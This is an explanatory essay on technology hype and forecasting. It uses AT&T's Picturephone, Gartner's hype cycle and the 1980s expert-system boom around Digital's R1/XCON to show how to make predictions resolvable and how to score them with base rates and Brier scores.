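# Technology hype and forecasting: what past claims about "the future" teach

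## What it means to call a technology the future

Technology forecasting means predicting which inventions will come into wide use, how soon and in what form. Engineers, investors, journalists and company executives all do it, often by announcing that some new product "is the future." Some of these products reshaped daily life, others vanished within a few years, and a few ideas came back decades later from a different company, in a form the original promoters never described. Hype means public expectations of a technology that exceed the current evidence for them, so a hyped technology can still succeed.

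Such announcements are hard to judge because each one usually contains at least five separate claims:

1. The device works.
2. It becomes affordable for its intended users.
3. Many people adopt it.
4. They adopt it by a certain date.
5. A named firm or design wins the market, or a named social change follows.

A demonstration can establish the first of these claims in an afternoon, and much of the excitement around a new product comes from demonstrations. The rest take years to settle, and each depends to some degree on the ones before it. Someone who is 80 percent sure of each claim, given that the earlier ones hold, should be only about 33 percent sure of all five together (0.8 multiplied by itself five times). Famous disappointments failed on different claims. Expert systems, programs that applied human specialists' rules, worked in narrow domains but made little progress outside them.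 Investors in the dot-com boom were right that the internet would spread but wrong about how fast and which companies would win. The Segway scooter worked well but found few buyers.

### A claim that was partly right

AT&T's Picturephone, a video telephone that went on sale in 1970, did well on some measures and badly on others. Julius Molnar, executive vice president of Bell Labs, the company's research arm, introduced the service in a 1969 Bell Labs magazine issue titled *The Picture of the Future*. Fifty years earlier, Molnar wrote, people had kept in touch mainly by letter and telegram, and the telephone had since overtaken both. He predicted that Picturephone would displace existing means of communication in the same way "before the turn of the century." He also expected it to replace many trips for shopping and business, which would reduce the need for dense cities and might stop traffic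 from getting steadily worse.

Picturephone worked. It showed a picture of about 250 lines, 30 times a second, on a screen roughly five inches square. An ordinary call used one pair of copper wires, and Picturephone added two more, one for the picture in each direction, with equipment about every mile to correct the signal. Beyond six miles, the network converted picture and voice into a digital stream of 6.3 megabits per second. Bell Labs tried out 41 sets in Westinghouse offices in Pittsburgh and New York and reported that users were enthusiastic. Their colleagues also had sets, though, so this is weak evidence that strangers would pay for one. Noll's 1992 review, *Anatomy of a failure*, called the technology an impressive success and the service a market failure.

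The Picturephone was expensive and sold poorly almost from the start. A set cost $160 a month plus per-minute charges, according to NYU's *The Picturephone Mod II*. AT&T expected 100,000 subscribers by 1975, a million by 1980 and three million by the mid-1980s. But a year after the Pittsburgh launch, the city had only 33 sets, according to Frederic Schwarz's *Sometimes A Dumb Notion* in Invention & Technology. Sales in Chicago peaked at 453 in early 1973, and AT&T gave up that year.

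Ten years after Molnar's deadline, only 19 percent of American adults had ever made a video call, according to a Pew survey reported in *Skype, Apple FaceTime, Google Chat Spur Video Calling* (Boulton, 2010). By April 2021, 81 percent had talked to someone by video since the pandemic began, according to Pew Research Center's *How the internet and technology shaped Americans' personal experiences amid COVID-19*. They used internet services such as Zoom and FaceTime, on devices that many of them already owned for other reasons. The historian Andrew Meade McGee, interviewed in *Fifty Years Into "Picturephones," CMU Revamps Original Machine With Modern Twist* (Alvino Young, 2020), argues that people often need a war or a crisis before they take up a technology that once seemed outlandish.

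Molnar was right that the machine would work and that most people would eventually use something like it, but wrong about the product and off by about two decades on the date. The prediction that video would displace other ways of communicating has still not come true. In February 2026 YouGov surveyed 2,442 American adults and found that 21 percent used video calls several times a week, against 58 percent for voice calls and 85 percent for messaging. Molnar had ranked writing below speech because written forms were "essentially one-way communications," yet 68 percent said that messaging had replaced at least some of their phone calls. Molnar also predicted thinner cities and lighter traffic but attached no figure to either, so nobody can score those predictions.

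### Turning a slogan into a resolvable claim

"Video calling is the future" can never be proved false, because a believer can always reply that the future has not arrived yet. A resolvable claim is a prediction with a measure, a threshold and a date, so that people who disagree about the technology can still agree on whether the prediction came true. Molnar's vision could be made resolvable as "By December 31, 1999, at least half of American adults will make a video call at least once a week, according to a nationally representative survey." That prediction would have been false by a wide margin, because only 19 percent of American adults had ever made a video call by 2010.

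Small changes in wording change whether the claim passes. If the date is April 2021, it just about passes, since Pew's figures for people who had used video calls at least weekly during the pandemic add up to 50 percent. If the question is instead whether people had made any video call at all, it passes easily, at 81 percent. If the claim requires half of adults to call several times a week in 2026, it fails, at 21 percent. Forecasters need to fix the wording beforehand because a promoter and a skeptic could each choose a wording afterward that supports their view. Naming a regular statistical series in advance also helps. For example, Statistics Austria's *ICT usage in households* (2025) reports an annual survey of people aged 16 to 74 under EU-wide definitions, and its figure for video calls rose from 69 percent in 2024 to 74 percent in 2025.

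In a speech in November 2001, Bill Gates, then chairman of Microsoft, made both a testable prediction and an untestable one. According to Microsoft's *Gates Showcases Tablet PC, Xbox at COMDEX* (2001), he predicted that the Tablet PC, a Windows computer used with a pen, would be "the most popular form of PC sold in America" within five years. This can be tested because it gives a measure (sales by type of PC), a threshold (first place) and a date. The prediction was wrong. Microsoft's tablets never caught on with consumers, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Does Microsoft have an iPad-killing tablet in the works?* (2010), whereas Apple's iPad sold in the millions soon after it appeared in 2010. Gates had a sound idea about tablets but was wrong about when they would succeed and which company would sell them. He also said of the Xbox console that gaming "will never be the same again," which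 no sales figure could confirm or refute.

A forecast needs more than a date before anyone can check it. Levermore (2023), in *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 "Expert Survey on Progress in AI"*, tried to check 32 predictions by machine learning researchers about when particular tasks would become "feasible." The survey had defined a feasible task as one that a top laboratory could implement within a year if it chose to. Outsiders cannot observe what a laboratory could do but has not done, so Levermore counted only public achievements and conceded that the judgments were somewhat subjective. Vague words for probability also make forecasts hard to check. In *Guessing Games*, an episode of the podcast Hidden Brain, the psychologist Philip Tetlock pointed out that people take "a distinct possibility" to mean anything from about 20 to about 80 percent, so a forecaster who uses the phrase cannot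 be shown to be wrong.

### Base rates and the Brier score

A forecaster can estimate the probability of a resolvable claim, and a sensible first step is to check how similar claims turned out. The reference class is the set of past cases the forecaster treats as comparable. The base rate is the share of those cases in which the predicted outcome happened. If 30 of 100 comparable products reached a million users within ten years, the base rate for that outcome is 30 percent.

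Deciding which technologies are comparable is difficult. In 1969 Molnar could have grouped Picturephone with the telephone and expected similar success, as the article did. By 2000 a skeptic could have grouped it with other video telephones and found mostly flops, among them AT&T's own color VideoPhone of 1992. Neither class is the correct one, and each leaves out something that mattered, such as the spread of cheap internet connections. A forecaster can at least choose the class before looking at the results, and check whether another reasonable choice would change the estimate much.

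Forecasters commonly use the Brier score to measure how good a set of probabilities was. Brier (1950) devised it for the US Weather Bureau in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*. Under older schemes, forecasters there could raise their marks by "hedging" or "playing the system", and so ended up forecasting something other than what they believed. The Brier score is the average squared difference between each probability, written as a number from 0 to 1, and the outcome, written as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better, and perfect forecasts score 0.

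Suppose that people call ten technologies the future and four of them succeed. Here is how four forecasters would do if each gave the same probability to all ten:

| Probability given each time | Squared gap for each of the 4 successes | Squared gap for each of the 6 failures | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.49 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 40% | 0.36 | 0.16 | 0.24 |
| 10% | 0.81 | 0.01 | 0.33 |

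For the forecaster who said 90 percent, the sum is (4 × 0.01 + 6 × 0.81) ÷ 10 = 0.49. This is almost twice as bad as always saying 50 percent, which requires no knowledge at all. The best single number to repeat is 40 percent, the base rate, and a little algebra shows why. If a forecaster always says *p* and the event happens a fraction *b* of the time, the score equals (*p* − *b*)² + *b*(1 − *b*). The second term is out of the forecaster's hands. The first is zero only when *p* equals *b*. (Brier added up the gaps for the event and for its absence, so the original scale runs from 0 to 2 and its figures are double these.)

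The forecaster who said 40 percent is also well calibrated, which means that their stated probabilities match how often the predicted things happen. Of all the events to which a well-calibrated forecaster gives a 40 percent chance, about 40 percent occur. Brier checked the calibration of 85 rain forecasts and found that it rained after no more than half of those that put the chance of rain at 80 percent or higher. The forecaster who made them should have given lower probabilities in those cases.

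Forecasting skill takes more than calibration. The 40 percent forecaster has no idea which four technologies will succeed. Someone who gave 80 percent to each of the four winners and 20 percent to each of the six losers would score 0.04, which is far better, even though those forecasts were somewhat underconfident. A Brier score therefore means little until it is compared with the score from forecasting the base rate every time. Levermore's AI researchers scored 0.19, compared with 0.25 for always saying 50 percent. But Levermore judged that 10 of the 32 tasks had been achieved, so always saying 31 percent would have scored about 0.21. The researchers did only slightly better than that, although nobody knew the 31 percent figure in advance, and Levermore thinks that rounding the forecasts down made them look worse than they were.

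All of this assumes that the scorer has the full set. Selection bias is error that arises when the choice of cases depends on how they turned out. Of the same ten technologies, a business magazine that looks back at the early believers in today's successful products will find only the four winners, on which the 90 percent forecaster scores 0.01 and seems a visionary. Someone who writes a list of famous flops will find only the six losers, on which the same person, with the same 90 percent forecasts, scores 0.81 and seems a fool.

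### Promotion and dismissal

The last row of the table shows a forecaster who dismissed all ten technologies. Giving each a 10 percent chance of success scores 0.33, which is worse than giving each a 50 percent chance. It beats the enthusiast's 0.49 only because most of the ten failed. Had six succeeded, the two scores would be reversed. Forecasters can be overconfident when they dismiss a technology as well as when they promote one, and any fair account of technology forecasting has to examine both.

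Noll argued that the Picturephone's failure had little to do with technology or cost. He thought it an "inescapable conclusion" that most customers had little need to see the person they were talking to. Some years later, Schwarz called it the technology of the future that "always has been, always will be," and described it as a solution in search of a problem. Within about two decades, four in five American adults were making video calls. Noll may well have been right about the customers of the 1970s, and the fact that some people still prefer voice calls gives some support to the view that video adds less than its promoters supposed. But video calling surged once a call cost next to nothing and most acquaintances could receive one, which makes it hard to believe that the Picturephone's price and the tiny number of people one could reach with it didn't matter.

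The same people can err in both directions. Tetlock's *Superforecasting* follows up on an earlier study of 82,361 predictions by 284 experts in fields such as political science and economics. About 15 percent of the events those experts gave little or no chance happened, and about 27 percent of the events they considered certain did not. Those questions were mostly political, but a similar pattern for technology appeared in a tournament that began in 2022. Its 169 participants included experts in the relevant fields and "superforecasters," people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the superforecasters gave a 2.3 percent chance, and the experts 8.6 percent, to AI systems reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, as they did in July 2025. One unlikely event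 proves little, but across four measures of AI progress the superforecasters had given the actual results an average chance of only 9.7 percent. Both groups were too hopeful about clean energy. Their median forecasts for the 2024 price of hydrogen made with renewable electricity were $4.50 and $3.50 a kilogram, and the real price was $7.50.

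## Gartner's hype cycle and how well it fits the record

Forecasters sometimes promote a technology too eagerly and sometimes dismiss it too soon. The best-known model of technology hype, Gartner's hype cycle, treats these as two stages in the life of the same technology. Gartner, an American company that sells research and advice about information technology, publishes charts on which expectations of a technology rise to a peak, collapse into a "trough of disillusionment," and then recover as the technology matures. If most technologies followed this path, forecasters could expect disappointment whenever they saw excitement, and eventual success whenever they saw disappointment.

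### Where the curve came from

Jackie Fenn, a Gartner analyst, drew the curve in 1995, during her first year at the company, for a report called *When to Leap on the Hype Cycle*. In 1992 Howard Fosdick had published an article in Enterprise Systems Journal with a graph in which publicity for a new technology peaks well before the technology is useful to a company's computing department. According to David Gerard, a system administrator who writes critically about cryptocurrency, Fenn adapted both the graph and Fosdick's phrase "hype phase." Gerard objects to the adaptation on the grounds that Fosdick wanted to help readers tell the technologies that would fail from those that might not, and never assumed that a technology past its peak would recover.

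Fenn told Pollock and Williams about other influences, which they report in *After Hype* (2026), a study of how the technology industry produces and manages hype. She took the idea for the stage names from *The Pilgrim's Progress*, John Bunyan's religious allegory, in which a traveler passes through despair on the way to salvation. She also drew on economists' theories of long waves of growth and decline. Those waves keep going up and down, whereas Fenn's curve ends on a stable plateau, and most of the argument about the model concerns that ending.

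The technologies on the first chart had very different futures. Object-oriented programming, a way of organizing software, became commonplace. "Emergent computing" disappeared. Speech recognition seemed nearly ready in 1995 but took decades longer. Clients liked the chart and asked Fenn when she would update it, and Gartner began to publish new ones every year. Its reputation grew after one of Fenn's colleagues used the curve in 1999 to warn of a crash in internet businesses. Gartner now produces more than 100 charts for different fields and industries.

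### The five phases

Linden and Fenn (2003), in *Understanding Gartner's Hype Cycles*, set out the phases in detail for Gartner's clients. They tied the curve to adoption, measured as a share of the technology's "target audience":

| Phase | What happens | Adoption |
|---|---|---|
| Technology trigger | A breakthrough, demonstration or press release attracts publicity. Usually only laboratory prototypes exist. | None, or close to it |
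| Peak of inflated expectations | Media coverage runs ahead of performance. Startups multiply, and early products are expensive or hard to use. | Almost none |
| Trough of disillusionment | Trials fail publicly, coverage turns negative and then fades, and suppliers merge or close. | Under 5 percent |
| Slope of enlightenment | Suppliers release better products, and users learn what the technology is good for. | Often well under 5 percent at first, then rising |
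| Plateau of productivity | Mainstream buyers adopt, and growth is at its fastest. | About 30 percent at the start |

Suppose a technology is meant for 10,000 hospitals. At the height of the excitement, hardly any of them use it. When the press gives up on it, fewer than 500 do, and the plateau begins when about 3,000 do. So almost all the talk, good and bad, happens before most of the intended users have tried the product. Early products may also cost far more than they eventually will. Linden and Fenn gave the example of Bluetooth headsets, which sold for $200 in 2002, though Linden and Fenn expected the chip inside to end up costing about $5.

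Linden and Fenn expected a "normal" technology to take five to eight years to reach the plateau, a "fast-track" technology two to four years, and a "long-fuse" technology a decade or two.

The vertical axis is harder to pin down. Linden and Fenn labeled it "visibility," while later versions of the chart label it "expectations." The two can move in opposite directions, as when a product fails in public and people hear more about it but expect less of it. In *The role of expectation in innovation evolution*, a review of research on the model, Shi and Herniman (2023) criticize Gartner for this ambiguity. According to Linden and Fenn, media speculation drives the early part of the curve, while better products and growing adoption drive the later part. Gerard argues that the curve therefore switches from measuring talk to measuring success somewhere near the bottom of the trough.

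### How analysts decide where a technology goes

Gartner's analysts place a technology on the curve by consensus, without a formula, after assessing both its hype and its maturity. Linden and Fenn say that hype guides the placement more than maturity does in the early phases, when little is known about how well a technology works. Evidence about performance and adoption counts for more later.

The left half of Gartner's chart is close to a description. If analysts put a technology at the peak because everyone is talking about it, that attention cannot also confirm the model. Only the forecast of what happens next could turn out wrong.

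The same technology can also be at two points on the cycle at once. In 2003 speech recognition was on the slope for call centers and in the trough for desktop computers, which makes sense because the two uses had different requirements. Saying that speech recognition was in the trough is therefore incomplete without specifying the use.

Analysts described the process to Pollock and Williams as a long negotiation. Each dot on a chart may have a different owner, and one analyst said that as many as 400 people could help place the dots on a single chart. Analysts consult sales forecasts, suppliers, clients and sometimes Google Trends, and then argue. Colleagues demand evidence even where it is hard to find, which guards against one person's enthusiasm. Analysts admitted that such enthusiasm was a real danger, since people tend to think the field they study is further along than it is. One said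 that less experienced analysts feel they have to move their dots forward every year.

Gartner sometimes moves a dot backward, although the same analyst said this never happens because it would amount to admitting a mistake. Between the 2023 and 2024 charts for artificial intelligence, Gartner moved back cloud AI services and edge AI, which runs on local devices instead of in distant data centers. It presented such changes as refinements. Anyone scoring the charts therefore has to use the original editions, since a later one may quietly correct an earlier forecast.

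### Exceptions for every outcome

Linden and Fenn knew that many technologies do not follow the curve, and they named the ways in which a technology can depart from it:

| What happens | Linden and Fenn's description | Some of their examples |
|---|---|---|
| It spreads quickly and skips the peak and trough | Fast-track | Instant messaging, text messaging |
| It takes one or two decades | Long-fuse | Email, the internet |
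| It swings repeatedly between enthusiasm and disappointment | Phoenix | Artificial intelligence, biometrics |
| It works, but too few people want it | Ghost | Interactive TV, internet terminals |
| A rival replaces it before the plateau | Extinct | Analog high-definition TV |
| It survives only in specialized uses | Niche | Expert systems, virtual reality |
| It disappears into other products | Embedded | Push technology, which sends users content they did not request each time |

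Each of these terms describes something real, and "ghost" would fit the Picturephone well. But together they leave no outcome that would count against the model, because there are terms for technologies that rise without falling, fall without rising, do both several times or vanish.

Some technologies also had more than one label. In 2003 Linden and Fenn listed video on demand both as a long-fuse technology, which would take a decade or two to succeed, and as a ghost, which was available but not much wanted. One of the labels would have seemed right whether it took off or faded. The plateau is similarly flexible. It begins when about 30 percent of the target audience has adopted a technology, but Linden and Fenn note that the audience can shrink as people learn what the technology is good for. A product that disappoints 97 of every 100 intended users can still reach the plateau if analysts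 redefine its audience as the other three.

The labels would be more useful if analysts assigned them in advance, and Linden and Fenn give some signs to look for. Fast-track technologies are simple to use, offer high value, run on equipment people already have and have several strong suppliers. Long-fuse technologies tend to need new infrastructure, new regulation, scarce skills or advances in basic science, and may attract what they call "a science-fiction-style fascination." Video calling in 1970 fits the second description well because it needed extra wiring for each customer and enough other users on the network. But Linden and Fenn concede that the fastest technologies are hard to spot beforehand.

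Linden and Fenn wrote that "most technologies conform to the Hype Cycle," because people's reactions stay the same even as technologies change. The exceptions don't refute this general claim, but it can be tested, since "most" means more than half. A version specific enough to be proved right or wrong might read: "Of all the technologies that Gartner places at the peak in 2027, more than half will lose at least half their press coverage and then reach 30 percent of a target audience named in 2027, by the end of 2037." Gartner would need to name the audience, the measure of coverage and the full list of technologies before anyone knew the results.

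### What happened to the listed technologies

Nobody seems to have run that test, but several people have reviewed the old charts. *8 Lessons from 20 Years of Hype Cycles* (2016), by Michael Mullany, an investor at Icon Ventures, covers two decades of Gartner's emerging-technology charts and more than 200 technologies. Icon Ventures said Gartner's predictions had held up "not that well." Only a handful of the technologies, including cloud computing and 3D printing, had appeared early and then moved through the phases in roughly the expected order.

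Some technologies stayed just as far from success as the years passed. Gartner considered quantum computing more than a decade away in 2000, and Mullany thought it probably still was in 2016, according to Boing Boing's *Why tech predictors are so terrible at the job* (2017). Brain-computer interfaces had made progress in controlling artificial limbs, but general use still seemed at least ten years off. Others arrived with almost no warning. The smartphone appeared on the slope in 2006, apparently without ever having been at the peak, as Gerard points out. Analysts now tell new colleagues to "remember the smartphone" as a warning of what they can miss.

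Mullany concluded that "the median technology doesn't obey the Hype Cycle" and attributed people's belief that it does to two errors of memory. They unconsciously improve their recollection of past predictions, and they remember successful technologies, which are all around them, more easily than failed ones. That explanation is plausible, but counting entries on a chart cannot show how people remember.

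The count is solid evidence that Gartner's charts rarely tracked a technology from beginning to end. It is weaker evidence about the technologies themselves, because Gartner removes entries for its own reasons. One analyst told Pollock and Williams that Gartner now gives technologies a maximum "shelf life" of three years on the chart, to make room for new ones. A normal technology is supposed to take five to eight years to reach the plateau, so it could follow the curve perfectly and still leave the chart halfway. Gartner introduced the rule to clear out "perennial favourites," so it would not explain the gaps in the earliest charts. Still, anyone who repeats Mullany's exercise will have to trace what happened to technologies after Gartner dropped them.

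The academic researchers Dedehayir and Steinert (2016) reached a similar verdict in *The hype cycle model*. They searched Gartner's own technology databases for evidence of hype cycles and found that the results did not match Gartner's reports. The mismatch is more telling because Gartner's analysts had chosen the technologies and recorded the data, which should have favored the model. Dedehayir and Steinert did not deny that hype exists, but proposed looking for peaks, disappointments and recoveries within older models of how technologies develop, such as the S-curve, which shows adoption starting slowly, speeding up and leveling off. For example, a rush of patents or research spending might mark a burst of hype on an otherwise ordinary S-curve.

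Evidence for the hype itself is better. Shi and Herniman describe a study in which Alkemade and Suurs analyzed several thousand public statements about biofuels in the Netherlands between 2000 and 2008 and found signs of hype-cycle dynamics in all three fuels they examined. Other researchers have found similar patterns in patents, media coverage and internet searches. But Shi and Herniman judge that this literature has done little more than confirm that the phenomenon occurs. A rise and fall in attention is easier to find than a recovery, and a few cases in which both occurred do not show how common the full cycle is.

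Web traffic and event attendance often fail to capture what people felt or expected at the time, according to *Hype and Adoption of Generative Artificial Intelligence Applications* (2025), which suggests scoring the sentiment of social media posts over time instead. That would make the hype cycle's vertical axis less vague, although people who post about a technology may not resemble those who eventually buy it.

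### Why "a fifth" is not a success rate

The Economist estimated in *Artificial intelligence is losing hype* (August 2024) that perhaps a fifth of breakthrough technologies go through the full cycle, from innovation through excitement and despondency to widespread adoption. It also estimated that six in ten of those that fall into the trough do not rise again.

Many technologies spread widely without any dramatic rise and fall, so the first figure doesn't mean that 80 percent of hyped technologies fail. Even combined, the two estimates leave the overall success rate uncertain. Suppose both apply to the same 100 technologies, and every technology that climbs out of the trough is eventually widely adopted. Twenty complete the cycle. These must be the four in ten that recover from the trough, so 50 fall into it and 30 stay there. The other 50 never enter the trough. The overall success rate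 would be 70 percent if all of those succeeded and 20 percent if none did.

For a technology in the trough, the more useful number is the 40 percent base rate of recovery, since this is the stage at which people most often invoke the hype cycle. Gerard notes that promoters of Bitcoin and blockchain, the shared-ledger technology behind it, regularly use the curve to explain away failure, arguing that because prices or interest have collapsed, the slope must come next. The argument appeals to people when they have the least evidence that the technology will recover. If 40 percent recover, a forecaster who gives every technology in the trough a 90 percent chance will score far worse than one who says 40 percent each time. The 40 percent estimate also applies to technologies that Gartner has put there more recently, such as driverless cars and generative AI, unless the forecaster has specific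 reasons to expect them to do better or worse than average.

The 40 percent could be too low, because some technologies that "do not rise again" may do so after the count. A count in 1990 would have listed video calling as a permanent failure. Whether a late revival should count depends partly on the definition, since video calling came back but the people who invested in Picturephone sets did not get their money back.

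The way Gartner selects technologies for its charts also biases any success rate calculated from them. In a 2010 press release carried by PresseBox, Fenn explained that the emerging-technologies chart includes technologies with particularly high levels of hype and less recognized ones that Gartner expects to have a large impact. Gartner (2016) drew on more than 2,000 technologies for its 2016 edition, and only a small minority can fit on one chart. Analysts therefore choose technologies partly for the hype that the curve is supposed to explain.

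Attention to a technology varies from year to year, so one chosen when it is getting unusually high attention will usually get less a few years later, whatever its worth. A chart of technologies chosen this way would contain many peaks followed by declines even if technologies in general did not tend to follow a hype cycle. If Gartner's analysts have any skill at choosing technologies for their expected impact, their picks will also succeed more often than the average new technology. These two effects do not cancel out neatly, and a base rate from the charts applies only to technologies that resemble the ones Gartner lists.

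### A guide to timing

Defenders of the hype cycle can reply that this is too much to expect of it. Fenn told Pollock and Williams that the first version was mainly a warning to buyers. Linden and Fenn reduced its message to advising companies not to adopt a technology just because others are excited about it, and not to ignore one just because it has disappointed people. They called the chart an educational tool and recommended other methods for choosing between technologies, such as scorecards that rate the options against each other.

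The advice on when to adopt a technology depends on the type of company. Gartner sorted companies into aggressive adopters (Type A), moderate ones (Type B) and conservative ones (Type C). Even a Type A company should adopt before the trough only when the technology matters to its strategy. Types B and C would usually do better to wait for others to find the faults, unless adopting early would serve an important business goal. Fenn said that companies should pursue a technology that is valuable to them even while everyone else is talking about its failures.

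This is sound advice, and most of it would hold even if the curve were wrong. A hospital that finds a speech-recognition system accurate enough for its doctors has a good reason to buy it, whether or not speech recognition becomes popular everywhere. The trough can be a good time to buy because products have improved and suppliers need customers.

The curve matters when the value of a purchase depends on other people adopting the same technology later. A company might spend $1 million now on a system that will be worth $3 million if the technology recovers and nothing if it does not. If recovery were certain, the expected gain would be $2 million. At a 40 percent chance of recovery it is only $200,000, and at 30 percent the company should expect to lose $100,000. The purchase may still make sense at 40 percent, but a manager who assumes that technologies always recover from the trough will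 overestimate the expected gain by a factor of ten.

Gartner has moved some way toward admitting this. Its 2018 guide includes a category called "obsolete before plateau" for innovations that will fail in the market or lose to competing solutions. But Gartner still tells clients that its method shows "how a technology or application will evolve over time," so it is fair to judge the method as a forecast.

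### How the chart changes what it describes

The chart influences the technologies on it, because the people who sell and buy them read it. Analysts told Pollock and Williams that suppliers sometimes change their plans to fit a technology's position, speeding up some projects and cutting back others. One said that large American banks had relied partly on the charts to decide how to spend their innovation budgets. Readers could also take a removal made to free up space as a judgment on the technology. When Gartner dropped "big data," the analysis of very large data sets, people in that business were dismayed, and commentators wondered whether the technology had progressed more slowly than expected.

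Mistakes can be costly for the same reason. An analyst recalled clients who had bought a technology early because Gartner had said it would move at a certain speed. The technology languished, and they couldn't deploy it.

Pollock and Williams argue that Gartner's analysts do more than observe hype. They give it stages and a likely ending, which lets managers plan around it, and they sell advice on how to do so. Fenn instead calls the chart "a mirror held up to reality" and points out that booms and busts are far older than Gartner. Both views can be partly right. Tulip and railway speculation happened without the chart, but if a manager buys a technology in the trough because the chart shows a recovery ahead, that money might help the supplier bring the recovery about.

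This complicates any test of the model. If enough buyers trusted the curve, some technologies would recover because of that trust, making the curve look more accurate than it otherwise would. Warnings about the peak could also have the opposite effect, by keeping buyers away from a technology that only needed more customers. Pollock and Williams drew their evidence mostly from analysts, and they acknowledge that they had limited contact with the companies that use the charts to decide what to buy. It is still unknown how often a technology's position on a chart has changed whether it succeeded.

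## Expert systems and the limits of narrow success

Linden and Fenn listed expert systems, programs that apply human specialists' rules, among their "niche" technologies, which survive only in specialized uses. In the mid-1980s, many large companies had expected these programs to take over decisions throughout the business. They had some good evidence, since one expert system was saving its owner tens of millions of dollars a year, but they wrongly assumed that most other tasks would resemble the one it handled.

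### How an expert system works

An expert system has three main parts. The rule memory holds if-then statements, which programmers write after interviewing specialists. The working memory holds the facts of the current case. The inference engine compares the rules with the facts, picks a rule whose conditions are all met and carries out its instruction, which programmers call firing the rule. Firing a rule changes the facts, so different rules match on the next cycle. *The State of the Art* (Johnson, 1984) gives an example from Mycin, a program for diagnosing infections. If bacteria have infected the blood, the sample came from a normally sterile part of the body and the bacteria probably entered through the gut, then there is "suggestive evidence" that they are of a type called bacteroides.

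The most famous expert system, R1, worked out how to assemble computers for Digital Equipment Corporation, which later renamed it XCON. Digital let customers choose their own parts, so almost every order was unique, and someone had to check that the parts would fit and work together. The company had tried and failed to automate this with ordinary programs. *The Formative Years* (McDermott, 1981) describes how a team at Carnegie Mellon University succeeded by using rules. R1 checked each order, added missing parts and drew diagrams showing where each of about 90 components should go.

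An invented order, much simpler than a real one, shows the method. A customer orders a disk drive and a terminal interface, a circuit board that connects terminals to the computer and takes up two slots. The computer has a backplane (the board that other boards plug into) with six free slots, and a panel with room for the interface's connectors. The customer has forgotten to order the controller that the disk drive needs, which takes up three slots. The program has four rules:

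1. If the task is checking the order, and the order includes a disk drive but no controller, add a controller.
2. If the task is checking the order, change the task to placing boards.
3. If the task is placing boards, a board has no place yet, and a backplane has enough free slots, put the board there.
4. If the task is placing boards, a terminal interface has no place yet, a backplane has enough free slots, and the panel has room for the connectors, put the interface there and reserve the panel space.

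| Cycle | Rules that match | Rule that fires | What changes in working memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 and 2 | 1 | The order now includes a controller |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | The task is now placing boards |
| 3 | 3 and 4 | 4 | The interface has a place, and four slots remain |
| 4 | 3 | 3 | The controller has a place, and one slot remains |
| 5 | None | None | Nothing, so the program stops |

When two rules matched, R1's engine favored the one that used more of the facts, on the assumption that its author had written it for that special situation. That is why rule 1 fires before rule 2, and why rule 4 places the terminal interface instead of rule 3. (Rule 3 also matches the controller in cycle 3, but the order in which the two boards go in makes no difference here.)

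Programmers could add a fifth rule without rewriting the other four, which was a large part of the method's appeal. But if Digital then released a controller that worked only in a new kind of backplane, rule 3 would still match, the program would put the controller in the wrong place, and no rule would catch the mistake. A technician might notice, because technicians know what a backplane is for, and the program's four rules don't include that knowledge.

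### Why R1 worked

The first version of R1 had about 250 rules, took about three months of one person's work and could handle simple orders. By September 1979 it had about 750 rules. McDermott was surprised that the special cases needed twice as many rules as the basic task. Digital then gave R1 50 recent orders and had six specialists check the results. R1 made 12 mistakes, all easy to fix. Ten of them concerned details that human configurers did not work out in advance.

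People at Digital expected R1 to get at least 90 percent of orders right soon afterward. Instead, from May to December 1980, factory staff filed problem reports on about 40 percent of orders. About a fifth of those reports were misunderstandings, and another fifth came from data entry errors. The rest, covering about 24 percent of orders, came from faults in R1's own rules or parts list. That was the same rate as in the test, even though the team had fixed every mistake the test revealed. McDermott attributed this to R1 having processed only a tiny fraction of the possible orders, so new ones kept exposing gaps. The program improved with use. By 1986 it had processed 80,000 orders with 95 to 98 percent accuracy, according to Middlesex University's *Configuration with R1/XCon (1978)*.

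The task also suited the method unusually well. Configuring a computer took about 1,000 steps, with an average of three possible ways to continue at each. A program that tried every combination would face 3¹⁰⁰⁰ possibilities, a number with 478 digits. Unlike many other tasks, configuration did not require this search, because with enough rules R1 could always identify a correct next step and never had to undo an earlier one.

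The team was also lucky not to have started with Digital's older PDP-11 computers, as it nearly did. Those had more than ten times as many components and less definite rules for combining them, and McDermott thought Digital would probably never have adopted R1 if the team had started there. The project's managers worked hard to keep their colleagues from expecting too much. After R1 succeeded at Digital, where few people had believed in it, its fame led other companies to expect similar results.

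### The boom

By 1986 R1 was saving Digital an estimated $40 million a year, according to a textbook by Russell and Norvig quoted in Luke Muehlhauser's *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?* (2016). Time's *Putting Knowledge to Work*, from about 1987, put the figure at $25 million. Either was an excellent return on a program that had taken less than one person-year of work to reach the factory, even counting the cost of the dozen people Digital hired to look after it.

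Other companies followed. The textbook reports that by 1988 Digital had 40 expert systems, DuPont had 100 in use and 500 in development, and nearly every major American corporation had its own AI group. The AI industry grew from a few million dollars in 1980 to billions in 1988, though that total includes robots, vision systems and specialized hardware as well as expert systems. Time's *How to Clone an Expert* reports that a leading AI conference drew 10,000 people in 1985, including investment bankers and military officers, compared with 900 at a similar meeting five years earlier.

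R1 was unusual. DuPont's 100 systems together saved about $10 million a year, or roughly $100,000 each, while R1 saved at least 250 times that average. Small systems could still be worth building, since DuPont's AI director, Ed Mahler, told Time that even the most sophisticated ones now ran on personal computers. But a manager who took R1 as typical would have expected far too much. The counts were also unreliable, because Time credited DuPont with 200 systems in use about a year before the textbook's figure of 100. Mahler expected 2,000 by 1990.

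Governments spent heavily as well. In 1981 Japan announced its Fifth Generation project, a ten-year plan to build intelligent computers. The United States responded with the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation, a research consortium. Britain, which had cut its AI funding after a critical 1973 report, responded with the Alvey program, which paid for research on knowledge-based systems, chips, software engineering and speech technology. Because the American and British efforts were reactions to Japan's, the three were not independent votes of confidence in AI.

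*If It Works, It's Not AI* (Phillips, 1999), an MIT thesis on the AI companies of the 1980s, describes how the alarm spread. In 1983 the Stanford professor Edward Feigenbaum and the writer Pamela McCorduck published a book about Japan's challenge that, in Phillips's view, aimed to scare readers into action. Feigenbaum stood to gain if they acted, because he had co-founded two companies that sold expert-system software and services. The fears proved unfounded. The Japanese project did not meet all its goals, which later writers blamed on excessive expectations, the difficulty of setting up a new kind of research institute and a lack of enthusiasm among researchers.

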